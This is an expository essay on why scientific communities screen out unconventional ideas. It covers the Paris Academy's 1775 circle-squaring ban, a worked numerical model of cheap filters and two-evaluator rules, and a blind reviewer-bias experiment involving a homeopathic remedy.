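# Why unconventional ideas are shouted down, and whether cheap filters on bad ideas slow real change

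## Why communities screen new ideas cheaply

Scientific communities receive far more proposals than their members can study. They quickly reject most of them on rough signs, such as a claim that sounds implausible, an author without standing, or a conclusion far from what the field already believes. People whose ideas are rejected this way often complain that the practice is hostile and delays discoveries, and they have occasionally been right. Those who reject the ideas reply that nearly all of them are wrong. In one of the best-documented cases, the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris voted on 3 May 1775 to stop examining attempts to square the circle.

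### The Paris Academy's resolution of 1775

Squaring a circle means constructing a square of the same area with only a compass and straightedge. Greek geometers posed the problem, and mostly scholars worked on it until the late seventeenth century. In the eighteenth it became a popular craze, which Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*, reconstructed from the minutes and archived letters of the Paris Academy of Sciences. The Academy had received more than three hundred memoirs on the subject since 1686. Jacob identified about 150 of the people who wrote them, including soldiers, priests, a physician and a lawyer.

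La Frainaye, a valet to the duke of Orléans, wrote the memoir that set off the vote. He put π at 256/81, about 3.16, by defining the square root of a quantity as one eighth of it. The Academy had sent him a severe critique of an earlier attempt in 1772. This time the members considered whether to keep accepting papers on this and similar subjects, which took up a good deal of time "without any fruit". They voted neither to receive nor to examine any more memoirs on squaring the circle, trisecting the angle or perpetual-motion machines. The mathematician E. W. Hobson, in a passage that Quotewise reproduces, also lists doubling the cube among the banned subjects.

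The Academy printed its reasons. James Gregory and Isaac Newton had given proofs that a related and more general problem has no solution, so presumably the circle could not be squared either. In more than seventy years of writing critiques, the academicians had found that refuting circle-squarers never made them give up. The Academy also wanted to end a rumour that governments had promised large rewards for a solution. Finally, it cited compassion, because the obsession had ruined several families.

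The appeal to humanity is the weakest of these reasons. Jacob found that barely ten of the 150 authors behaved unreasonably in defending their work. There was indeed a rumour of a prize, though only about one circle-squarer in ten asked for money. The rumour owed much to garbled reports of the will of the magistrate Rouillé de Meslay, who left the Academy funds for two prizes, one of them for better ways of finding longitude at sea. By 1717 a literary newspaper had turned part of the bequest into a payment for squaring the circle. The rumour outlasted the Academy's announcement. In 1852, according to Scientific American's *Perpetual Motion*, many Americans still believed that the French Academy and the Royal Society had standing prizes for squaring the circle and for perpetual motion.

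The mathematical reason was weaker than it sounds. Lützen (2014), in *17th century arguments for the impossibility of the indefinite and the definite circle quadrature*, separates two problems that mathematicians of that century did not always distinguish. The indefinite quadrature asks for the area of any sector of a circle, given the radius and the chord, while the definite quadrature asks only for the area of the whole circle. The proofs the Academy cited were about the indefinite problem, and a problem with no general solution can still be solvable in a particular case. For example, no general formula in roots solves every fifth-degree equation, yet anyone can solve x⁵ = 32. Johann Heinrich Lambert had also proved in the 1760s that π is irrational, though the result drew little notice at the time. Irrationality does not rule out a quadrature either, since √2 is irrational and is the diagonal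 of a unit square.

Ferdinand Lindemann proved in 1882 that squaring the circle is impossible by showing that π is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Compass and straightedge yield only lengths that do solve such equations, as Petzold (2007), in *E. W. Hobson's "Squaring the Circle"*, explains, so they cannot produce √π. The Academy had banned the problem 107 years earlier. It had also banned doubling the cube and trisecting the angle, 62 years before Pierre Wantzel published the proof that both are impossible in 1837. The Academy stopped taking proposals for perpetual motion because the earlier ones had failed, according to BBVA OpenMind's *The Perpetual Motion Machine*, and physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics, which rule such machines out, only in the second half of the nineteenth century. There were theoretical grounds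 for doubt before that, though nobody could be certain. *Perpetual Movement*, an early *Encyclopaedia Britannica* entry, says that the principles of mechanics probably forbid it.

The academicians wrote in their volume for 1701 that if geometers would settle for strong likelihood instead of proof, they would long ago have agreed that nobody could square the circle. The academicians did not act on that opinion for three quarters of a century. By 1775, the main changes were in the workload and in who was willing to do the work. Jean d'Alembert, the mathematician behind the ban, had spent 1742 to 1745 reporting on ten successive memoirs by a monk named Ancelot, all with the same mistake. After that he more or less gave up, and in 1746 he just wrote on another author's memoir that it was worthless. Several colleagues disagreed with him and thought that circle-squarers could learn. One of them,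 the astronomer Edme-Sébastien Jeaurat, handled nearly all the memoirs for over ten years, but in 1775 he took over the Academy's astronomical almanac and no longer had the time.

### The vocabulary of filtering

A rule like the Academy's is a cheap filter, meaning a quick rule or glance that rejects most proposals before anyone examines them in full. After May 1775, a secretary could reject a memoir by its title alone. A gate is a point where someone applies a filter. The Academy was one gate, and journal editors, grant panels and internet forum moderators are others.

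A filter can reject an idea that is correct or valuable (a false rejection) or accept one that is wrong or worthless (a false acceptance). Making a filter stricter usually reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. How worthwhile that is depends heavily on the base rate, the share of good ideas among all those proposed. After three hundred memoirs and no success, the academicians could reasonably put the base rate for circle-squaring near zero. Mathematicians have known since 1882 that it was exactly zero, which means the Academy never rejected a correct construction.

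This makes the case easier than most. A ban on a whole topic is safe only if nothing useful can come from it, and even here the academicians drew their rule too widely. It covered any memoir on squaring the circle, which would have included a proof that the thing is impossible. They seem to have recognised the problem, because in 1777, two years after the ban, they did report on a memoir called "On the impossibility of squaring the circle". Jacob suspects that the title had raised hopes of a real proof, but its author was theorising about points as tiny, perfectly round bodies. False solutions had also prompted good mathematics in the past. Christiaan Huygens published his *Cyclometry* in response to a mistaken quadrature of 1647, although La Frainaye's square roots would probably not have given him anything to work with.

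The Academy already had a more discriminating filter. François Nicole, a member who had refuted many circle-squarers, had drawn up tables of the sizes of polygons with more and more sides, some just inside a circle and some just outside. The circle always lies between the two, so a claimed value of π outside those limits is wrong, and a commissioner (the member appointed to report on a memoir) could see this without calculating anything. In 1751 Nicole and a colleague used this method to refute an author who had put the circumference at 69/22 of the diameter, about 3.136, which is too small because an inscribed polygon already gives 3.139. Unlike a ban on the topic, such a table cannot reject a correct value, but it takes more work to use when the error is small. That same year an author named Clerget sent in a value that was right to six decimal places, and to refute it Nicole had to go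 up to a polygon of 24,576 sides and write four folio pages. Clerget answered with a 65-page rejoinder to his critics in Paris, Berlin and Montpellier.

Circle-squaring was an unconventional idea, which here means a proposal that conflicts with what most informed people in a field currently believe, whether or not it is true. Most kinds of unconventional idea, unlike circle-squaring, are occasionally right, so quick filters reject some good ones. For example, Hobson, who wrote a history of circle-squaring in 1913, was one of two Cambridge professors who, according to Petzold, returned the letters of the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan without comment. Strange formulas from an unknown clerk in Madras must have looked much like the other mail that mathematicians get from strangers.

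The mistake did little harm, because a third Cambridge mathematician, G. H. Hardy, read what Ramanujan sent him and brought him to England. Gates are independent when their mistakes are unrelated, so an idea rejected at one still has a fair chance at the next. Hardy's judgement was independent of Hobson's. By contrast, the Academy of Lyon expressly followed Paris when it adopted the same resolution in 1783. Jacob found no equivalent vote in London or Berlin, but the ban seems to have prevailed across Europe, so a circle-squarer who had failed in Paris could expect the same answer elsewhere.

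### Disbelief, neglect and ridicule

"Rejection" covers several things that happened to these authors. Members of a community can examine an idea and not be persuaded, decline to examine it, or ridicule or shut out its author. The Academy's files contain examples of each.

In 1767 Alexandre Pingré declined to accept a formula for the length of the circumference sent by an author named Chimoni. Chimoni had no grounds for complaint, since Pingré had tried the formula on three different arcs, got 3.1417, 3.1425 and 3.1463, and explained over four pages that it was an approximation that improved as the arc shrank.

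The Academy began declining to examine submissions long before the vote. It appointed four or five commissioners for learned subjects, but one or two at most for circle-squaring. It also mislaid submissions, and a third of the memoirs it "forgot" in 1754 were about squaring the circle. The astronomer Jean-Sylvain Bailly defended this in 1769. He said the Academy ought to listen to everyone, but if circle-squarers could appeal to fresh commissioners, every member would have had a turn before the circle-squarers were convinced they were wrong.

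Some of the reports were also abusive. In 1750 one commissioner concluded that an author knew as little geometry as arithmetic. In 1767 Étienne Bézout, ordinarily among the more patient members, described another author's letters as continual drivel. The reports were not public, but their subjects sometimes learned what was in them. One of these, Vausenville, complained in 1779 that nobody had been able to mention the problem since 1747 without being thought mad and ignorant. His complaint about the tone had some merit, but he was not a neutral witness. That year he also took members of the Academy to court and demanded 150,000 livres, and he was wrong about the prize he thought he was owed.

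A shortage of time can justify declining to read something, but not insulting its author, since insults also take time to write. The academicians of Lyon avoided insults in 1783. They privately accepted their commissioner's view that the latest memoir was a delirium, wrote to its author in terms meant to spare his pride, and resolved to keep silent about all such papers from then on. Ridicule can also discourage people who have not submitted anything yet. Jacob wonders whether the old embarrassment over circle-squaring still influenced Charles Hermite a century later, when he proved that the number e is transcendental but said he would not attempt the same for π. Jacob only raises the question, and a simpler explanation is that the problem was very hard. Lindemann solved it nine years after Hermite's proof.

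### Barber's paper, and three claims to keep apart

Vausenville called the 1775 vote an act of despotism against the progress of the sciences. The first systematic statement of that charge by someone who was not trying to square the circle was "Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery", which the American sociologist Bernard Barber published in *Science* in September 1961. In the subtitle, Barber complained that scholars had not scrutinized this source of resistance as they had religious and ideological ones. He attributed some of scientists' resistance to ideas they already held, such as an established theory or a fixed view of proper method, and some to social position, such as an author's low standing or training in another specialty.

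One of his stories resembles the cases in the Academy's files. The physicist Lord Rayleigh submitted a paper to the British Association, but his name was somehow missing from it, and the committee rejected it as the work of a crank. After learning who had written it, the members found merit in the paper.

In a letter on resistance to scientific discovery, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg counted 173 citations to Barber's paper and treated it as the starting point of a long discussion among sociologists (Lederberg 2004). Current Contents (1992) also lists the paper among Barber's collected studies. The paper's weakness is its choice of cases. Barber collected discoveries that scientists had resisted and that turned out to be right. He did not count the wrong ideas that scientists had resisted in the same way and for the same reasons, so his examples show that scientists sometimes reject correct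 ideas, but not how often.

Barber's readers, and people who complain of being shouted down, tend to conflate three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that unconventional ideas are treated worse than their merits warrant. A high rejection rate does not establish this, because fair judges would also reject most proposals if few were good. The claim would be established if the same work got a different reception when only the author's name or the direction of the conclusion changed. The Rayleigh story is evidence of this kind, but it is one anecdote.

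The claim that this treatment substantially delays correct ideas is a separate one. Delay here means the time between an idea's first serious statement and its acceptance by the field. An unfair rejection may delay an idea by a few weeks if the next screen is independent of the first, or by decades if Max Planck was right that new truths gain acceptance only as their opponents die. Filters do not cause every delay, because good evidence for a correct idea sometimes takes years to arrive.

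Even if both of those claims hold, another filter would not necessarily do better with an amount of work people could manage. The Academy had tried several. Jeaurat's patient reports and Nicole's tables did not curb submissions. Nor did the learned history of the problem that Jean-Étienne Montucla published in 1754, partly to discourage further attempts. The people he hoped to discourage could not follow it. Submissions did drop between 1756 and 1760, but Jacob attributes that chiefly to the Seven Years' War and food shortages, and they climbed again afterwards. The ban meant that the academicians no longer had to read submissions, but people kept writing them. In 1785 Pierre Lanous, who had been too poor to go to school, told the Academy that by the will of God he had found a way to square the circle, and asked for the prize.

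## What a cheap filter gains and loses in numbers

Unlike the Paris academicians with their circle-squarers, most editors and funders receive a few unconventional ideas that are right, so their quick rejections lose some good ones. A small invented example is enough to work out what that loss depends on.

### One editor and a thousand proposals

Suppose an editor receives 1,000 proposals, and 10 of them are good. A full examination of a proposal takes her five days and always gives the right answer. A glance takes a tenth of a day, but only 60% of good proposals pass it, and so do 5% of bad ones.

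If she examines everything, she spends 5,000 days and finds all 10 good ideas, at 500 days each. If she glances first, she spends 100 days glancing and rejects four of the good ideas. She then spends another 278 days examining the six good ideas and about 50 bad ones that remain. The total is 378 days, or about 63 for each good idea she finds.

Few editors have 5,000 days. An editor with only 378 days and no filter could examine about 75 proposals picked at random, and on average she would find less than one good idea. With the glance, she finds six in the same time. Filters do lose good ideas, but an editor this short of time loses more without one.

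The four good ideas the editor missed are among about 944 rejected proposals. Examining all of those would take nearly 1,200 days for each good idea found, more than twice as many as with no filter. In a field with better proposals, where 100 of the 1,000 were good, the glance would reduce the time per good idea from 50 days to about 10. The editor would reject 40 good ideas, but she could recover them at about 112 days each.

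An editor who refuses all 1,000 proposals unread is right about 990 of them, which makes her 99% accurate, but she never finds a good one. The editor who glances would be right just under 95% of the time if she treated the glance as her final verdict. She scores lower even though she tries to tell good ideas from bad ones, because when nearly all proposals are bad, accuracy mostly measures how often a person says no.

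A sceptic who dismisses every strange claim will have a record of being right almost every time, but their next dismissal carries no information, because they would have dismissed a good idea too. After the glancing editor rejects a proposal, the chance that it is good drops from 1% to about 0.4%. After the other editor rejects it, the chance is still 1%. It also stays at 1% if ten people reject the proposal out of habit, though they may look like a consensus of ten experts.

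### Two evaluators instead of one

The obvious way to rescue good ideas is to have a second person review them. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986), the economists Sah and Stiglitz worked out how errors change when two fallible evaluators judge the same projects. A hierarchy accepts a project only if both evaluators approve it, while a polyarchy accepts it if either one does. If each evaluator passes a project with probability p, and their mistakes are unrelated, a hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and a polyarchy with probability p(2 − p).

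With the editor's figures, a hierarchy passes 36% of good ideas and 0.25% of bad ones, while a polyarchy passes 84% of good ideas and 9.75% of bad ones. The table applies both rules to the 1,000 proposals. It assumes that the second evaluator glances at a proposal only when that could change the result, and that every proposal that passes gets a full examination.

| Rule | Good ideas found (of 10) | Bad ideas examined (of 990) | Days of work | Days per good idea found |
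|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | 3.6 | 2.5 | 136 | 38 |
| One evaluator | 6 | 49.5 | 378 | 63 |
| Either can approve | 8.4 | 96.5 | 719 | 86 |
| Examine everything | 10 | 990 | 5,000 | 500 |

The last column makes the strictest rule look best, which is misleading for anyone who cares about the good ideas that rule rejects. Switching from one evaluator to a polyarchy adds 2.4 good ideas at about 142 days each. Going from there to examining everything adds the last 1.6 at nearly 2,700 days each. Someone willing to spend up to 200 days on each extra good idea should therefore add the second evaluator but keep the filter.

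The two structures differ only in how they treat proposals that get one yes and one no. In the example, there are about 99 of these, and roughly one in twenty is good. Sah and Stiglitz first assumed that each evaluator's strictness was fixed. Under that assumption, if good and bad projects are equally common and a good one gains as much as a bad one loses, a polyarchy does better when an evaluator is more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one. As good projects become rarer, the advantage shifts towards the hierarchy.

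They then let evaluators choose how strict to be, and the second conclusion reversed. An evaluator in a polyarchy knows that nobody will recheck a yes and that others have already rejected some of the projects, so a higher bar works better. In the case they solved in full, a polyarchy made more profit whenever fewer than half of the projects were good. The higher bar keeps out most of the bad projects, and the second evaluation recovers some of the good ones. In science, a snap reaction to a strange claim is probably closer to the version with fixed standards, and a grant panel that sets its own cutoff is closer to the version where evaluators choose.

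In *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, Csaszar and Eklund (2026) restated the contrast in terms of attitudes to risk. A group that requires unanimity behaves more cautiously than its members do, and a group in which any one member can approve behaves more boldly. If unconventional ideas divide reviewers more than ordinary ones do, a unanimity rule will reject them disproportionately often, even when no reviewer is biased against them.

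### Rejection as delay

An author whose proposal fails at one gate can try another, in which case the filter delays the idea instead of stopping it. Suppose an author submits a good idea at once and, after each rejection, tries a new gate a year later. If the gates are independent and each passes a proportion p of good ideas, the average number of rejections before acceptance is (1 − p)/p, which is also the average wait in years. That wait is 0.67 years at a pass rate of 60% and nine years at 10%.

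The wait averages nine years, but about half of such ideas get through within six years, and about one in ten waits 22 years or longer. Authors also give up, and one who stops after three attempts gets a good idea through 94% of the time at the higher rate but only 27% of the time at the lower one.

The calculation treats all good ideas alike, which makes the filter look better than it is. Suppose five good ideas in eight look conventional and pass 90% of the time, while the other three look odd and pass 10% of the time. The overall pass rate is still 60%, so an editor who knew only that rate would have no reason to suspect a problem. But the average wait rises from 0.67 years to 3.4, and nearly all of it falls on the ideas that look odd.

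In the extreme case, every gate applies the same rule to the same surface features. Six of the editor's ten good ideas get through at the first attempt, and the other four never do, however often their authors try. If all 1,000 authors kept trying for five rounds, the four extra rounds would take another 378 days of glancing and let no new ideas through.

With independent gates, five rounds would find 9.9 of the 10 good ideas. Bad ideas would also get more chances, and about 224 of them would reach a full examination. The total would still be about 1,620 days, less than a third of the time needed to examine everything. Bailly's objection to fresh commissioners was sound for circle-squaring, where nobody could be right. In a field where a few authors are right, fresh commissioners can find them with fairly little work, provided their judgments really are independent.

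In real gates, evaluators' errors are partly correlated. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, added correlated errors to Sah and Stiglitz's model. As the correlation approaches 1, a panel of any fixed size, under any voting rule, behaves like a single member. At lower correlations a bigger panel helps, but only up to a point. Li and Hai then measured the correlation among 28 language models, which cast 174,384 votes on whether to approve items such as factual claims and computer code. When one model answered the same question several times, its errors were almost perfectly correlated, and taking a majority of three answers hardly helped. Among openly available models from different families, the correlation was about 0.6. By their formula, if each evaluator is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, a majority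 vote of unlimited size is still wrong about 14% of the time, against 20% for one evaluator. Li and Hai did not test people, and the errors of human experts in one field may be more or less correlated than those of the models.

Evaluating projects in sequence also takes time, even when everyone approves. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) pointed out in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* that an accepted project in a hierarchy has to wait for approval at every level, while in a polyarchy it can go ahead as soon as one person approves it. A committee whose members all judge at once is the fastest, but it uses the most labour because every member has to evaluate every project.

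### When an extra stage makes the choice worse

In the editor's case the full examination is perfect, so it can only improve on the glance. *Dynamic screening* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2022) studies a case in which every stage makes errors and the number of winners is fixed in advance, as it is for a prize or a grant round. In its example, a government wants to give a scarce preventive drug to the 5% of people at highest risk of an infection. Risk is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a simple test measures it with an error of up to 0.25 either way. The government can treat the top 5% on that test, or it can send the top 10% on to a better test, with an error of up to 0.2, and treat the half who score highest there.

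The second plan costs more and selects slightly worse. On these figures, the average risk of the people treated falls from about 0.925 to about 0.922, although an additional, more accurate test would be expected to raise it. To leave the second test something to decide, the government had to lower the cutoff on the first, which let in people at lower risk. The people who pass the first test also differ less in risk than the original population, so the second test's errors have more influence on who ranks highest.

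Lagziel and Lehrer prove that adding a second screening stage lowers the quality of what is accepted whenever the accepted share is small enough and both stages make a substantial part of the rejections. When the accepted share is large (above about 70% in their example), the second stage raises quality. A long series of lenient stages, each rejecting only the clearly poor cases, comes close to a perfect choice. They add that requiring two referees to approve amounts to a two-stage process. A journal or funder that accepts very few submissions could therefore lower the quality of what it accepts by adding one more referee with a veto.

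The result depends on discarding information. In the drug example, the government discards the first score once it has the second. A panel that weighed both could always ignore the second, so having the second score could not make its decisions worse on average. The danger is greatest where each stage passes on only a yes or a no, which is roughly how desk rejection followed by outside review works at many journals.

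### When an idea is worth examining

All these comparisons depend on how much a good idea is worth. The simplest rule is to examine a proposal when the probability that it is right, multiplied by its value if right, outweighs the resources needed to examine it. In *Rationally warranted promise*, Duerr and Fischer (2025) develop a cost-benefit account of this kind for scientific ideas, which they say was inspired by the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce.

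We can measure the value of a good idea by the number of days the editor would give up to have one more. A full examination takes five days. Before the glance, a proposal has a 1% chance of being good, so examining it is worthwhile if a good idea is worth more than 500 days to her. If the proposal survives the glance, its chance rises to about 11% and the threshold falls to 46 days. If it fails, the threshold rises to about 1,180 days. Once she counts the time spent glancing, the filter is the best policy when a good idea is worth between roughly 63 and 1,160 days. She should ignore the whole pile if a good idea is worth less than that. If it is worth more, she should examine everything without glancing first, because even the proposals the filter would reject are worth five days each.

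The upper limit matters most for unconventional ideas. A filter that is sensible for routine papers can be a mistake for proposals that would be very valuable if they succeeded, even if the glance is just as reliable for them and the base rate just as low.

Philosophers of science have argued about a similar asymmetry under the name of inductive risk, which Carl Hempel used to mean the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that when mistakes would have consequences outside science, scientists have to weigh those consequences in deciding how much evidence is enough. Her examples are animal studies of whether dioxins cause cancer. A stricter standard of statistical significance produces fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers, and researchers can reduce both errors only with a better test, such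 as one that uses more animals. Similarly, the editor can lose fewer good ideas without examining more bad ones only if her glance becomes more accurate.

Some philosophers dispute Douglas's conclusion. Ernan McMullin held that weighing practical consequences is the job of whoever applies the science. Douglas replies that the public treats scientists' statements as authoritative, and that scientists make many risky choices before any result reaches a decision-maker. Isaac Levi, whose objection *Inductive Risk* lists, separated accepting a hypothesis as true from acting on it. The threshold rule doesn't depend on who is right, because spending five days on a proposal is an action, and an editor can do it while believing that the proposal is almost certainly wrong.

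The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. One of his examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers at the company that supplied its booster seals warned that the seals could fail in the cold and recommended delaying the launch. A NASA official said he was appalled by the recommendation, the company's managers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle exploded on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers had put the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it closer to 1 in 100. The engineers' estimate makes a delay worth a thousand times as much as the NASA managers' estimate does.

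Price mainly criticizes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argues that dismissing a warning of catastrophe requires much more certainty than continuing to examine it, and he doubts that the editors had grounds for such certainty. In *Gatekeeping*, Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026) extend this principle to missed benefits. They count it as a serious harm to wrongly exclude cold fusion, a disputed but potentially cheap and clean source of energy.

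### Claims of enormous stakes

The editor knows how much work an examination takes, but she may have only the author's word for the idea's value, and anyone can claim a large one. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger promises an astronomical reward for the victim's wallet. The perpetual-motion inventors who wrote to the Paris Academy made similar promises, although most of them were presumably sincere. A working machine would have been worth more than almost any other invention, so if the academicians had judged the memoirs only by that potential value, they would have had to read every one.

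Price calls this objection reasonable. He answers that practical decisions have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, and that the objection hardly matters in the AI debate, where the probabilities claimed are far from tiny. The second answer covers only that debate. The first works for a warning from senior researchers, but it relies on the author's standing, which is one of the rough signs that cheap filters already use, so it would not have helped an unknown author like Ramanujan.

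A more general reply is that a claim's probability of being right should fall as its claimed value rises. If authors who promise a thousand times as much are right a thousandth as often, the expected value is the same, and the bigger promise deserves no extra attention. This pattern is plausible, since a grand claim is as easy to write as a modest one. An editor could check it against past claims, but a limited record can't establish a very low success rate. If one circle-squaring memoir in a hundred had been correct, there would still have been about a 5% chance of 300 failures in a row. The Academy's experience could therefore rule out a success rate much above 1%, but before the academicians could conclude that the rate was far lower, they needed an argument for why squaring the circle was impossible.

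Arguments can be wrong as well. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) recommends that estimates of very small risks allow for possible errors in the theory, model and calculation behind them. Suppose an argument puts an idea's chances at one in a million, but the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, in which case the idea's chances are 1%. The overall probability is then about eleven in a million, mostly because of the possible flaw. The Academy's appeal to proofs about the indefinite quadrature was flawed in this way.

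So the probability never reaches zero, and a large enough promised value will always outweigh it. The objection therefore defeats any version of the rule in which the author sets the value, but it is weaker if the examiner sets it. Every proposal for a new source of cheap energy would be worth about the same if it worked, so the value gives an editor a reason to take energy proposals seriously as a class, but not to prefer the one whose author is most enthusiastic. She has to choose among them by probability. She can also check a proposal in stages. A huge claim might justify half a day on the point where it is most likely to fail, the kind of check that Nicole's tables of polygons made possible for circle-squarers' claims, and she would spend the full five days only if it survived.

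### What the arithmetic leaves out

The most important number, the share of good ideas a filter rejects, is also the hardest to obtain. An editor who examines only the ideas that survive her first glance learns how many bad ones she let through, but not how many good ones she rejected. She could examine a random sample of her rejects, but if she spent 250 days on 50 of them, she would have about a 19% chance of finding even one good idea, so the audit would probably tell her very little. A filter that loses 40% of good ideas and one that loses 5% can therefore look much the same to her.

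The example also gives all ten good ideas the same value. Suppose instead that one is worth a hundred times as much as each of the others, and that it is among the four that fail the glance because it is the strangest. The filter still loses four of the ten ideas, but now loses about 94% of their total value. Whether the most valuable ideas tend to look strange is a factual question that the calculation can't settle.

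The example fixes the number of proposals at 1,000 whatever the editor does. But Sah and Stiglitz noted that inventors respond to their chances of acceptance, and that a hierarchy would have to offer bigger rewards than a polyarchy to draw the same effort from them. A strict filter may therefore lose ideas that nobody writes down, and even a perfect audit of the rejects would miss them.

Their models also leave out motives. The evaluators in the 1988 paper share the same objectives, differ only in judgement, and communicate only approval or disapproval. That description doesn't fit referees who turn down a rival's work, politely explain how to repair a paper they reject, or ridicule its author.

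## Why unconventional ideas meet hostility: explanations and experiments

Lack of time explains why editors reject most submissions, but not why referees sometimes sneer at them. This hostility has five common explanations, which could all be true at once. But they make different predictions about who will be hostile, to which ideas, and when, so experiments can in principle tell them apart.

### Five explanations

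The simplest explanation is that most unconventional ideas are wrong and checking them is tedious. A referee who has met the same mistake forty times will be impatient with the next author who makes it, as d'Alembert was with circle-squarers by 1746. If this fully explains the hostility, impatience should grow with the number of bad submissions a person has handled and fade when a claim is quick to check. The referee will doubt the conclusion, but has no reason to think less of careful work that supports it.

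Critics may also attack new ideas because doing so makes them look clever at little risk. The programmer and investor Paul Graham (2021), in *Crazy New Ideas*, points out that new ideas usually start out weak, while the accepted view has had years of repair. This makes a new idea easy to attack, and onlookers who overlook the difference give the attacker credit. Someone who develops a new idea gains in proportion to its eventual worth, but an attack looks about equally clever whatever its target. If this explanation is right, hostility should be worst in public and where nobody keeps a record of who was wrong. It should also fall on good and bad ideas alike.

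There is some evidence that the reward exists. In experiments the psychologist Teresa Amabile published in 1983 as "Brilliant but Cruel", readers judged the writers of negative book reviews more intelligent and expert, but less likeable, than the writers of positive ones. This doesn't establish that critics write harshly to win that credit.

Graham concedes that most implausible ideas are bad, but he makes an exception for those proposed by reasonable people with deep expertise. Such people know how odd the idea sounds, so if they propose it anyway, they probably know something their critics do not. He limits the claim mostly to mathematics, engineering and the hard sciences. The exception depends on who proposes the idea, yet he also calls rejecting an idea because of who proposed it the lowest form of dismissal.

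Another explanation is that established people defend the view on which they built their careers. Graham mentions this along with envy. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) describes a version that requires no cynicism. Researchers who spent years mastering one framework have strong reasons to keep using it, and referees trained in it hold a replacement to a higher standard than a refinement. Mabrok argues this from historical cases and an analogy with optimisation, but does not test it. If career defence is the cause, the hostility should come mainly from people whose own work would lose value, and colleagues in neighbouring fields should show little of it.

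Reviewers may also be bad at judging work that is far from what they know, because they apply concepts suited to other work and misunderstand it. A proposal may be far from one reviewer's expertise, as when a heart specialist reads about gut bacteria, or far from anything anyone has published. Only the second kind is likely to be unconventional.

The last explanation doesn't assume bad motives or bad judgement. The economist Philip Trammell has described how people who find a claim absurd stop listening early, so the people who know the case for it best are mostly those it has already persuaded. Suppose an argument has ten steps, and at each step one listener in ten is unconvinced and stops listening. Of 1,000 people who start, about 387 reach the last step and 349 accept it. So 90% of those who hear the whole argument believe it, but only 35% of those who started do. Every sceptic a believer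 meets will have rejected a step that nine in ten of the people who reached it accepted.

The proportions would be the same if the argument were unsound. Believers conclude that their critics are lazy or obtuse, while critics notice that everyone who knows the subject is a devotee, and both can point to evidence. An abrasive author makes this worse, because critics leave sooner and fewer objections reach the later steps. If this process is at work, people who chose to study an unconventional idea should think better of it than people randomly assigned to study it.

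### One report, two remedies

Karl Resch, Edzard Ernst and John Garrow ran the most direct test of whether referees mark work down for being unconventional, and published it in the *Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine* in 2000. They wrote a short report of a fictitious placebo-controlled trial of an appetite suppressant, in two versions that were identical except that one named the treatment as hydroxycitrate and the other as homeopathic sulphur. Ernst explains in *Are reviewers biased against unconventional therapies?* that they found 398 reviewers through Medline searches, sent each one version at random, and did not tell them they were in a study.

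The journalist Geoff Watts described the disguise in *Times Higher Education*. Garrow edited the *European Journal of Clinical Nutrition*, so he could use its headed paper and evaluation forms. The team invented an institute in Vienna and made up its authors by changing the initials of real researchers in the city. The deception nearly failed when one of Garrow's regular reviewers telephoned to ask why two colleagues had received almost the same paper. Robin Fox, who edited the journal that published the results, objected that such tricks could damage trust between editors and reviewers. Garrow asked how else anyone could learn how peer review works. He had a point, since people may act differently when they know they are in a trial, which *The present and future of peer review* lists among the weaknesses of trials in this area.

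Only 141 of the returned forms were usable. The odds of a high rating for importance were three times as great for hydroxycitrate as for sulphur, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 8.25, so the true difference could be negligible or very large. On a scale of 0 to 100, the median reviewer gave the orthodox version 67 and the homeopathic version 57, but scores for the same version varied by much more than that 10-point gap. The two versions may also have differed less than their labels suggest, because hydroxycitrate comes from the rind of a tropical fruit and companies sell it as a slimming supplement. Garrow told Watts he was surprised the gap was so small. He thought that a sound trial of an unconventional treatment had a good chance of publication, and that journals printed few such trials because few people ran them.

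Saul Green, in *Biased Reviewers?*, objected that the investigators had guaranteed a hostile reading by telling reviewers beforehand that one of the treatments was unconventional. This misdescribes the design, because each reviewer received what looked like an ordinary manuscript and had no reason to think a second version existed.

Green's other complaint, which was better, was to ask whether there was any scientific reason to expect the unconventional treatment, homeopathic sulphur, to work against obesity. Homeopaths often dilute their remedies until not one molecule of the original substance is likely to remain, so a reviewer could think poorly of the sulphur trial without any general prejudice against unconventional medicine. Because the experiment compared an ordinary treatment with one that was both unconventional and very implausible, it can't show whether reviewers objected to the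 unconventionality or the implausibility.

### What a low prior does and does not justify

Suppose a trial of this kind gives a positive result for 80% of the remedies that work and 5% of those that don't. A reviewer who thought beforehand that hydroxycitrate had a 50% chance of working would be 94% sure of it after a positive trial. A reviewer who gave homeopathic sulphur a 1% chance would be only 14% sure. Both have weighed the evidence correctly, so the second can reasonably still think that homeopathic sulphur probably doesn't work.

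Random assignment and a placebo group, however, are equally good methods in both versions, and a reviewer who rates them lower in the sulphur trial is judging the evidence by its conclusion. Only evidence could change that reviewer's 1%, so someone who did this consistently could never discover that they were wrong.

By this test Garrow's reviewers did fairly well. They scored eight aspects of the paper, including its methodology and reliability, and the two versions' scores did not differ significantly on any of them. With 141 forms the team could have missed a modest difference, but it found no sign that reviewers invented faults in a trial because they disliked the remedy.

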